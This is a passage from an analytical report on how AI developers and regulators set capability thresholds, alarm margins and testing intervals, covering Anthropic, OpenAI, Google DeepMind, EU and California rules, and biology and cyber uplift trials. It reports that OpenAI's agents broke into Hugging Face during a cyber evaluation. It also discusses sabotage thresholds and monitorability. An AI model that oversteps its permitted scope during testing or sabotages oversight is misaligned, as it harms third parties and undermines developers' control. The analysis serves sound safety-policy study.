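The values of 2, 10 and 0.5 points all come from checking rules against past events, which is impossible for an alarm about a catastrophe that AI has never caused. Even a rule that has caught six recessions out of six could miss up to 39 percent of future ones, at 95 percent confidence. For 15 out of 15 the limit is 18 percent, but only if somebody chose the rule before seeing the data. With no past events to check against, the limit on the share of missed events is 100 percent.

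The defence of the credit gap therefore doesn't help an AI developer, which must either make the trend estimate itself reliable or add the estimate's error to the margin.

A record without disasters also shows only one kind of error. If safeguards run for a year and nothing happens, the developer can see that the alarm may have been unnecessary, but it will see no missed alarms until the danger arrives. A developer that adjusts its threshold to match this record will therefore only find reasons to raise it. Michaillat's method also raised its threshold for a first warning after the slowdown, from 0.35 to 0.47 points. The 15 recessions kept that threshold from rising past 0.53, whereas an AI developer's record has no disasters to limit the increase.

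The case for a low alert level carries over better to AI. It rests on the facts that large earthquakes begin like small ones and that shaking varies widely around its forecast, so it doesn't require a record of past alarms. Similarly, a developer can't tell from one model's score whether progress is about to stall, and the damage a model with that score could do is even less certain than the shaking from an earthquake of known size.

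Seismologists also have a way to evaluate alerts for rare events. Even their large databases hold too few records of strong shaking to score alerts directly, so Minson and colleagues combined a rule for how much rarer larger earthquakes are with a formula for how shaking depends on an earthquake's size and distance. AI researchers could similarly collect smaller incidents, such as cases in which a model gave a criminal real but limited help. To learn anything about catastrophes from these incidents, researchers would need to know how the frequency of incidents falls as the harm grows, and no one has established that for AI.

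## How AI developers set capability thresholds

AI developers have no past catastrophes to learn from, so they base their thresholds on scenarios of how a model could do serious harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of thresholds and responses.

### What the companies measure and when they respond

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has four capability thresholds:

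- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the few experts who could design new weapons of this kind.
- AI systems have enough access and independence that they could plausibly sabotage their developer's work and make a later catastrophe more likely.
- AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which for now means research on AI itself.

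None of the four is defined by a test score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It wants developers to make a "strong argument" that their models are safe at each level, but doesn't specify what evidence that requires.

The research threshold is the most precise. Anthropic can declare it met based on progress it only expects, which is unusual among AI tripwires. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in November 2026, while saying that its newest released model had probably not reached the threshold.

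OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for each danger it tracks. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

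OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores, and investigates further when a model reaches one. It treats being unable to rule out a capability level as an alarm. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting its safety framework later that month.

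Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Below each one it sets an *alert threshold*, a score on an "early warning" test that should flag a model before it reaches the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the danger is and draws up a response. It has said it may lower the alert threshold or test more often if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. This design is the closest to the margin formula, which also moves the alarm when the trend changes.

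| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company measures** | Dangerous abilities, judged from tests and other evidence | Scores on automated tests, then deeper investigation | Scores on early-warning tests |
| **Where the response starts** | When the company judges that a model has reached a threshold, or for AI research expects to reach it | When it can't rule out High or Critical | At the alert threshold |
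| **When it assesses models** | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus updates for much more capable models | Before and during deployment decisions | Often enough to catch a model before the critical level |
| **Size of the margin** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **What follows** | Planned safeguards and a published case that the benefits justify the risks | Safeguards before release or during development | A response plan |

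OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Tying reviews to these steps makes sense because each one exposes more people to the model. But a model can become dangerous partway through training, long before the first review.

The wording of the thresholds also makes the companies hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies treat cyber risk. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would probably cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It had earlier listed the risk without setting a threshold for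 it, and then left it out of the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, welcomes the clearer structure of the 2025 version but objects that the framework includes almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. If a company may count weak safeguards as sufficient, it can respond to every alarm on time and still leave people unprotected.

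### What happened to the margin

The first frameworks put numbers on the margin. They measured progress in *effective compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the calculation, using it triples a developer's effective compute on the same hardware.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It also wanted a buffer, so that a model at the alarm threshold would still need at least six times more effective compute to become dangerous. In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after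 every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

These steps are easier to judge as periods of time. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, the steps last as follows:

| Increase in effective compute | Time it takes |
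|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 months |
| Fourfold | 7.6 months |
| Sixfold | 9.8 months |

In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm threshold and the company learns nothing more until the next test. If that test comes three months later, 6.8 months of a sixfold buffer remain, enough for a six-month lead time. With tests every six months, only 3.8 months would remain. If the company tested only after each fourfold increase, without the three-month rule, 2.2 months would remain.

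Anthropic extended its testing interval to six months in October 2024. In the public log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to get better performance out of the model, and that it extended the interval to avoid rushed work. This is a fair reason, because a rushed test can make a model look weaker than it is, which uses up part of the safety margin before anyone notices. Some of Anthropic's earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or picking the best of several answers.

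In the same review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It said that nobody could yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do with six times more effective compute, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The next versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, but did not define that distance.

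A poor forecast is a strange reason to drop the number, because the margin exists to allow for what the developer can't predict. Under the margin formula, a more uncertain trend requires a larger margin. Anthropic could have kept the sixfold figure as a rough minimum. Dropping it made the policy more accurate about what the tests could establish, but left outsiders without a figure to check.

By early 2026, little margin remained below one threshold, the automation of AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it concluded that the model had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A test that depends on subjective judgement is a weak alarm, especially when the people judging work for the company that wants to release the model.

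### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its policy. The old policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to pause if it couldn't. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't commit the company to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

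Anthropic argues that the public's safety depends on all developers together. If the most careful one stopped, the others would keep going, and those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

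Anthropic kept one conditional promise to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will hold back development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such a lead is probably rare. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

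Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, counts the rewrite among the signs that the company is moving away from its mission. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin describes it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its model Mythos. Thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial.

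Both can be right, because Calvin is talking about promises and Amodei about conduct. The situation Anthropic describes with its competitors resembles the laboratory game, in which players gained little from their own payments and so had a reason to hold back. This is a good argument against expecting one company to carry the whole burden, but a weaker one for removing the commitment, since a conditional promise could have applied in more cases than when Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so, but it will be hard to tell whether they are while companies use thresholds that outsiders can't compare.

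Anthropic's current policy changed how a reading affects the company's response, and no particular reading obliges it to stop. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must publish its reasoning, with some redactions.

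The company can still slow down, and says it would strongly consider doing so. At the end of November 2026 it announced that it would delay its next frontier model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had declared about three weeks earlier that its AI research threshold had been met, but under its policy this did not by itself require a pause. A voluntary delay may protect people as well as a promised one, but outsiders could not have predicted this one from the policy.

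### Limit evals and precursor capabilities

If a developer sets a vague threshold, such as a model that could "significantly help" someone make a weapon, it has to decide later what kind of help to test for, perhaps when a release depends on the result. Karnofsky's "limit evals" are meant to settle that question in advance. In one such test, the model guides an amateur through a safe task that is as hard as making the weapon.

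Nobody would run a limit eval on every model, but it gives a definite target to people designing tests that are easier to run. Karnofsky suggests they look for an ability a model would need to pass the limit eval, perhaps finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure, and build a rule-out test for it.

He would reserve capability thresholds for threats that could plausibly cause over $100 billion of damage, or are fairly likely to cause over $10 billion. The damage must also remain high after society adapts. AI-assisted fraud may not meet this condition, because early cases would lead banks to improve their defences before losses became catastrophic.

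A necessary ability can also serve as an early alarm. People call this a *precursor capability*, and its advantage is easiest to see in a task with many steps. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of the steps in an attack, each calculated on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_K$$

AI developers draw on tests in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of success at each step and that its failure rate per step halves every four months.

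| Month | Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 90% | 3% |
| 8 | 95% | 19% |
| 12 | 97.5% | 44% |
| 16 | 98.75% | 67% |

If a developer tests only the complete attack, the model appears harmless for months and then improves very quickly. In month 4, there is about a 70 percent chance that all ten attempts at the whole attack would fail, even though the model's success rate per step is already 90 percent. An alarm set at that per-step rate would go off eight months before the model could complete nearly half of its attacks.

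The precursor must really be necessary, though. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can break into a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If these have a 30 and a 40 percent chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)(1 - 0.4) = 58\%$$

A model that is very bad at tricking employees still breaks in 40 percent of the time by attacking the software, so a poor score on one route rules out very little. In biology, a textbook or a friend might also give an amateur the help that the model can't.

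Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research, with milder responses. This would create a ladder of alarms like the one in the running example. Precursors are a natural choice for the lower steps, where the responses would cause little disruption.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have so far preferred to set thresholds on training compute, which can be measured without testing for dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The advantages of training compute as an alarm are that developers can measure it with little noise and know roughly how much they will use before training starts.

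A fixed threshold on a rising indicator covers more models every year. Suppose the largest training run has just reached the threshold and grows threefold a year, and each year developers release five models within each threefold band below the largest run. Five of the models released a year later would be above the threshold, and ten of those released the year after. The figures are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

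| Years after the largest run reaches the line | New models above the fixed line that year | All models so far above the fixed line | New models within a factor of three of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 5 |

The last column shows a threshold defined relative to the frontier, which rises with the largest training run. It keeps the regulator's workload steady and focuses attention on models with new abilities. With a fixed threshold, regulators spend more and more of their time on models well behind the best ones, and the alarms those models trigger are false if the models are harmless.

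A threshold set relative to the best current models can miss dangers that a fixed one would catch. Once the best models can help make a weapon, models further behind will gain the same ability a year or two later, and by then the threshold will have risen above them. A relative threshold suits unfamiliar dangers, which the most advanced models will probably show first, but it does little to prevent a known danger from spreading.

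Neither line falls automatically as training methods improve. If training a model to have a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ calculations today and methods become three times as efficient each year, it will take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in four years and 4 × 10²⁴ in five, which is below the European line. A fixed line can therefore be too low for most models and still miss a dangerous one that was trained very efficiently. Compute is more useful for deciding when to start testing a model than for measuring how dangerous it is. European law partly allows for this by letting developers argue that a model above the line is harmless and letting regulators change the line.

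### What the European code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a full alarm design. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, normally in terms of a model's abilities, including at least one tier that their models have not yet reached. They must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

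This is the first-passage problem, and a signatory could answer it by estimating the mean and spread of the crossing time. It could use the same estimate to check whether it still has its lead time. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the danger, the tests and the safeguards, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Two signatories with the same evidence could therefore choose very different alarm thresholds.

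California's law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. It defines an event as catastrophic if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if damage exceeds $1 billion, but it doesn't set the capability level at which a developer must act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Calvin criticises it as weaker than the company's main policy and says it has no binding rules for models that only Anthropic's staff use.

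Many companies were slow to adopt even the basic elements. Anterola and colleagues cite a review by METR of twelve published safety policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release, nine specified how often the company would test, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had some arrangement for accountability, but this is little use without a defined threshold to hold anyone to.

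Amodei now wants laws to make up for the shortcomings of voluntary promises. His proposals would require companies to assess the risks before training or using a new frontier model internally, and would let regulators block models whose risks are unacceptable. A rule that binds every developer would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but it would need a threshold that means the same thing at every company.

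### Two proposals for a common threshold

OpenAI's candidate is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company calls it the best basis for shared thresholds if developers use it alongside other evaluations. For a text of *N* words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

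where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the alarm would ring when the reading falls below a level.

With a long enough text, random noise in this indicator is tiny. But noise accounted for only 6 percent of the variance in the running example, while uncertainty about where the harm threshold lies accounted for 91 percent. Nobody knows the perplexity at which a model becomes dangerous. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that the measure also misses the gains from letting a model reason in steps. A developer could make a model much more capable that way without changing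 the indicator.

Pachocki also accepts that laboratories' values are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. OpenAI would base the first threshold mainly on *monitorability*, which is how reliably overseers can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is a sensible condition for going further because it depends on whether the safeguards still work, but it doesn't determine which perplexity to choose.

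Anterola and colleagues start from the harm instead. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year, *N*, by the chance of success, *P*, and the average damage, *h*. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with and without the model:

$$\text{added harm} = N_{\text{AI}}P_{\text{AI}}h_{\text{AI}} - N_0P_0h_0$$

They add this up over all types of attack and multiply it by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for general access through the developer's own servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights.

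Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $200 million. With the model, they make 15,000 attempts and 3 percent succeed, so the damage rises by $250 million to $450 million. If the developer multiplies that increase by 0.2 for restricted access and by 3 for downloadable weights, the added harm is $50 million with restricted access and $750 million with downloadable weights. With a limit of $500 million, the model would set off the alarm only if the developer let people download it.

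The method's main strength is that it compares companies using a single unit and accounts for how the danger depends on who gets the model. It also makes a developer state the assumptions behind its threshold, so that others can dispute them.

There is enough evidence on cyberattacks to calculate a rough limit. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised this cost by 0.2 percent would add $1 billion at the central estimate, $200 million at the low end and $2 billion at the high end. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. Tests on simulated networks give some idea of what AI agents can do, but they don't directly measure how often real attacks would succeed.

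The remaining inputs are the researchers' assumptions, chosen for illustration, and the evidence is weakest for the exposure factors. In the invented example, the exposure factor alone determined whether the alarm went off. Any figure for cyber is therefore a starting point for an auditor to challenge, and is too uncertain to write into law as it stands.

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for biological weapons. Attacks have been so rare that nobody can estimate the number of attempts or the chance of success from experience. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year and a success would cause $1 trillion of damage. If a model adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, it adds $1 billion of expected harm a year. If it adds a thousandth of a point, it adds $10 million. Nobody could distinguish these cases using the available evidence, yet they might fall on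 opposite sides of any reasonable limit.

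## What happened when AI models neared their thresholds

Developers have had to decide several times since May 2025 whether a new model was too close to a dangerous level, even without a numerical limit on added harm. These decisions are observations of an alarm system in use, but they are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the developers never set a period after which an alarm would count as false.

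### The biology alarms of 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. One group used a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, its report on how it tested the model. The internet group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63 percent, each plus or minus 13 points. The uplift is the ratio of the averages, 2.53.

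Anthropic's analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8, and significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below both levels, but Anthropic decided that this was too close to 2.8 to rule out danger.

The small size of the groups supports that decision, because it leaves the uplift uncertain. If 13 points is the standard deviation between participants and each group had nine people, a 95 percent interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If 13 points is already the 95 percent margin of error for the average, the interval runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8. Uplift had also risen steeply from the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 1.53 in the same trial.

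The upper bar had a flaw. With the internet group at 25 percent, even a perfect plan would score only four times as much, so the ratio could not have reached 5 however dangerous the model was. (Anthropic also gave an alternative bar of 0.8 for "raw uplift".)

Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block a narrow class of weapons information and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards. Its policy required them unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

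The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started building them before this alarm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began the work in anticipation of future models, although Sonnet 3.7 did not require the safeguards. The test result only determined when to switch them on. If Anthropic had started building them after the trial, it would have had to delay the release or go ahead without them.

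OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, it treated the model as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Few developers had a human trial to base such a decision on. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it compared.

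### Were those alarms early?

The best evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety filters. Both groups could use the rest of the internet.

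The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Both predictions had AI more than doubling the success rate. The observed difference is one person, in the other direction.

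With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is useful evidence against a very large uplift in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. If the interval comes from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 percent chance that the true uplift is above 2 and a 1 to 2 percent chance that it is above 2.8. If a doubling is the harm threshold and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of having crossed the threshold reaches 9 percent. The safeguards would then have been justified even after these results, but not if the harm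 threshold were 2.8. Neither company has said how much laboratory uplift its threshold corresponds to, and Anthropic's 2.8 refers to scores on written plans, so the trial can't settle whether Opus 4 had crossed it.

Partial progress was more informative than final success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner on average. Results at the 22 steps aren't independent, because a person who fails an early step also misses the later ones. But if AI helps people through early steps, a longer trial or a better model might have produced more final successes.

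The result also depends on how the participants used the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a worst case, since newer models and better tools could help more. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

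Anthropic could not have waited for this evidence, because the paper appeared nine months after the release of Opus 4, and the indicator in the running example doubles more than twice in that time. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions only one earlier laboratory study, a 2024 pilot in which eight people did fairly basic tasks. The pilot showed no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that hands-on skill might be a smaller barrier than many experts thought. The large trial supports that for growing cells but not for the harder tasks, which very few people finished.

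The alarms of 2025 were probably early, though perhaps by less than a year. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model met or exceeded the bar on every test for the same threshold except one, which involved evading the screening done by companies that make DNA. If those tests track the danger at all, the alarm for Opus 4 had some basis. It is harder to tell whether the danger now exists, because the safeguards are meant to prevent the attacks that would prove it.

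### A 2-times signal and a moving bar

Anthropic's next biology threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. To test for this, Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Before the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, it registered two warning signals: an uplift above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for the later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports on later testing.

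| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Uplift | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 40% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 50% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 67%, later given as 61% | 1.97 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 52% | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | – | 4.3 |

Opus 4.5 fell just short of the 2-times signal. Its group scored 66.8 percent, 1.97 times the internet group's score, which works out to 33.9 percent. The alarm would have gone off if the AI group had scored one percentage point higher or the internet group half a point lower.

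A trial of this kind can't reliably measure such small differences. If each group had nine people and the same 13-point standard deviation as in the weapon-planning trial, the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 would run from 1.5 to 2.6, and the chance that its true uplift was above 2 would be about 46 percent. The interval for Opus 4 would run from 1.3 to 2.6, so the trials can't show that one model helped more than the other. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an uplift of 1.82 from one of 1.97, Anthropic would need about 600 people in each of the four groups, and few virologists are willing to spend four days on such a trial.

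Larger groups would not have fixed the comparison either, because the conditions changed. The internet group scored about 27 percent with two days and 34 percent with four, so the uplift depends partly on the time limit. The system card for Opus 4.6 also revises Opus 4.5's score from 66.8 percent to 61, a change nearly six times as large as the margin by which Opus 4.5 had stayed below the signal.

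The lower score for Opus 4.6 is just as hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that the newer model was safer. The group using it had one day less than the group using Opus 4.5, and with nine people per group, a nine-point gap would be only 1.5 standard errors.

After more analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic also lowered the critical-failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, and the description of the new threshold no longer mentions the 2-times uplift. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose average of 6.6 failures was above both thresholds. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have set off the old alarm but was well above the new threshold.

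There is a reasonable case for the lower number. Anthropic thinks a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, so a protocol with four is useless. If all 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, protocols with no critical failure would be this common:

| Average number of critical failures | Protocols with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 1 in 3,700 |
| 4.5 (old bar) | 1 in 180 |
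| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 1 in 140 |
| 1.8 (new bar) | 1 in 7 |

Failures probably cluster in the work of weaker participants, so flawless protocols would be more common than the table suggests. Even so, the table shows that Anthropic gave up warning time when it adopted the new bar. At the old bar, almost every protocol would still fail, as it should when an alarm goes off early. At the new bar, perhaps one expert in seven would already have a protocol without critical errors. The new bar may be a better estimate of the harm threshold, but it leaves little margin below that threshold.

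More precise trials would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic wrote that it could rule out the threshold for Opus 4.5 less clearly than it would like, and that much of the uncertainty came from its limited understanding of state weapons programmes. In the running example, too, uncertainty about the harm threshold matters far more than measurement noise.

### Alarms that developers set aside

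Opus 4.5 also crossed a threshold in AI research. Anthropic had a set of research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would show that a model could not do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, so the tasks could not rule out that ability. That should count as an alarm, but Anthropic turned to other evidence, including a survey of 18 staff who used the model heavily. Nine of them said it at least doubled their productivity, and none thought it could replace a junior researcher.

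Anthropic may well have been right in November not to treat a research score just above the bar as an alarm. The tasks were short and well defined, while a researcher has to keep a project going for weeks. But in May it had treated a biology score just below the bar as an alarm. A bar gives no protection if the developer sets it aside once a model passes it, even for good reasons.

Anthropic then made this alarm less important by promising a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report was one of the main things the threshold would have required. A developer that responds the same way to every such model no longer has to decide which ones have crossed the threshold. This works for a written report, but few developers would agree to pause training for every such model.

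Another trial, by contrast, required proof of danger to trigger the alarm. Anthropic gave 20 biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, some working with AI and some without. It decided in advance that the result would count only if the groups differed significantly and some participants fully succeeded. The AI group scored about twice as high, but the graders broadly judged that no plan was both highly creative and likely to succeed, so the result did not trigger the alarm. With 20 people, a rule that requires proof of danger will miss many real dangers.

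In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but argues that the company's process is breaking down and is not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. The record supports this criticism of the process, but it can't show whether any of these models was too dangerous to release.

### Cyber: seven months from High to Critical

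On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached Critical, and two days later it began offering the model to a limited set of customers.

The warning of 7 August came 25 days before the declaration, less than a sixth of the six-month lead time in the running example. It may not have been an advance warning at all. Both announcements concerned the same model, so Astra may already have been at Critical on 7 August, and the 25 days may only be the time OpenAI took to be sure.

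Such a short warning can be enough if the developer responds by stopping. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It had also paused some other training for two weeks, as well as internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

February is the most important date for safeguards that take months to build. The High alarm came almost seven months before the Critical declaration, slightly longer than the assumed lead time. Tiered alarms should work this way, provided that the lower alarm prompts developers to start preparing for the higher one. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI used the time to prepare.

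The August warning came too late to prevent harm from OpenAI's own testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to METR's August 2026 investigation. The release date is therefore too late a deadline for an alarm about a model that can do damage during testing.

### When the indicator itself goes wrong

All these decisions relied on readings that can contain bias as well as noise. Averaging more independent readings reduces the noise, but bias pushes every reading in the same direction. If one reading has a standard deviation of *s* and a bias of *b*, the typical error of an average of *n* independent readings is

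$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

If the random error *s* is half a doubling and the bias *b* is one doubling, or four months' progress, a single reading has a typical error of 1.12 doublings. Averaging 25 readings reduces this only to 1.005 doublings, because averaging doesn't remove the bias.

The first problem with measuring the time horizon is a shortage of long tasks. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is 2.7 doublings, or almost eleven months of growth at the trend rate. In the running example, the harm threshold is 32 hours, and an alarm that allows only for the lead time should be set at 11.3 hours. Both lie within the interval, so the model could be anywhere from below the alarm to above the harm threshold.

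Most of this is noise from the choice of tasks. Adding more long tasks would reduce it, but rerunning the same tasks would not. Successive models share this error, so it acts like a bias for anyone tracking them.

The scoring method can matter even more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs. The lowest and highest figures differ by more than 4.5 doublings, or about 18 months of growth at the trend rate. That is more than the entire margin of 4.3 doublings in the running example, so the choice of scoring method alone could wipe out a developer's generous margin. Averaging the three figures would be meaningless because they measure different things.

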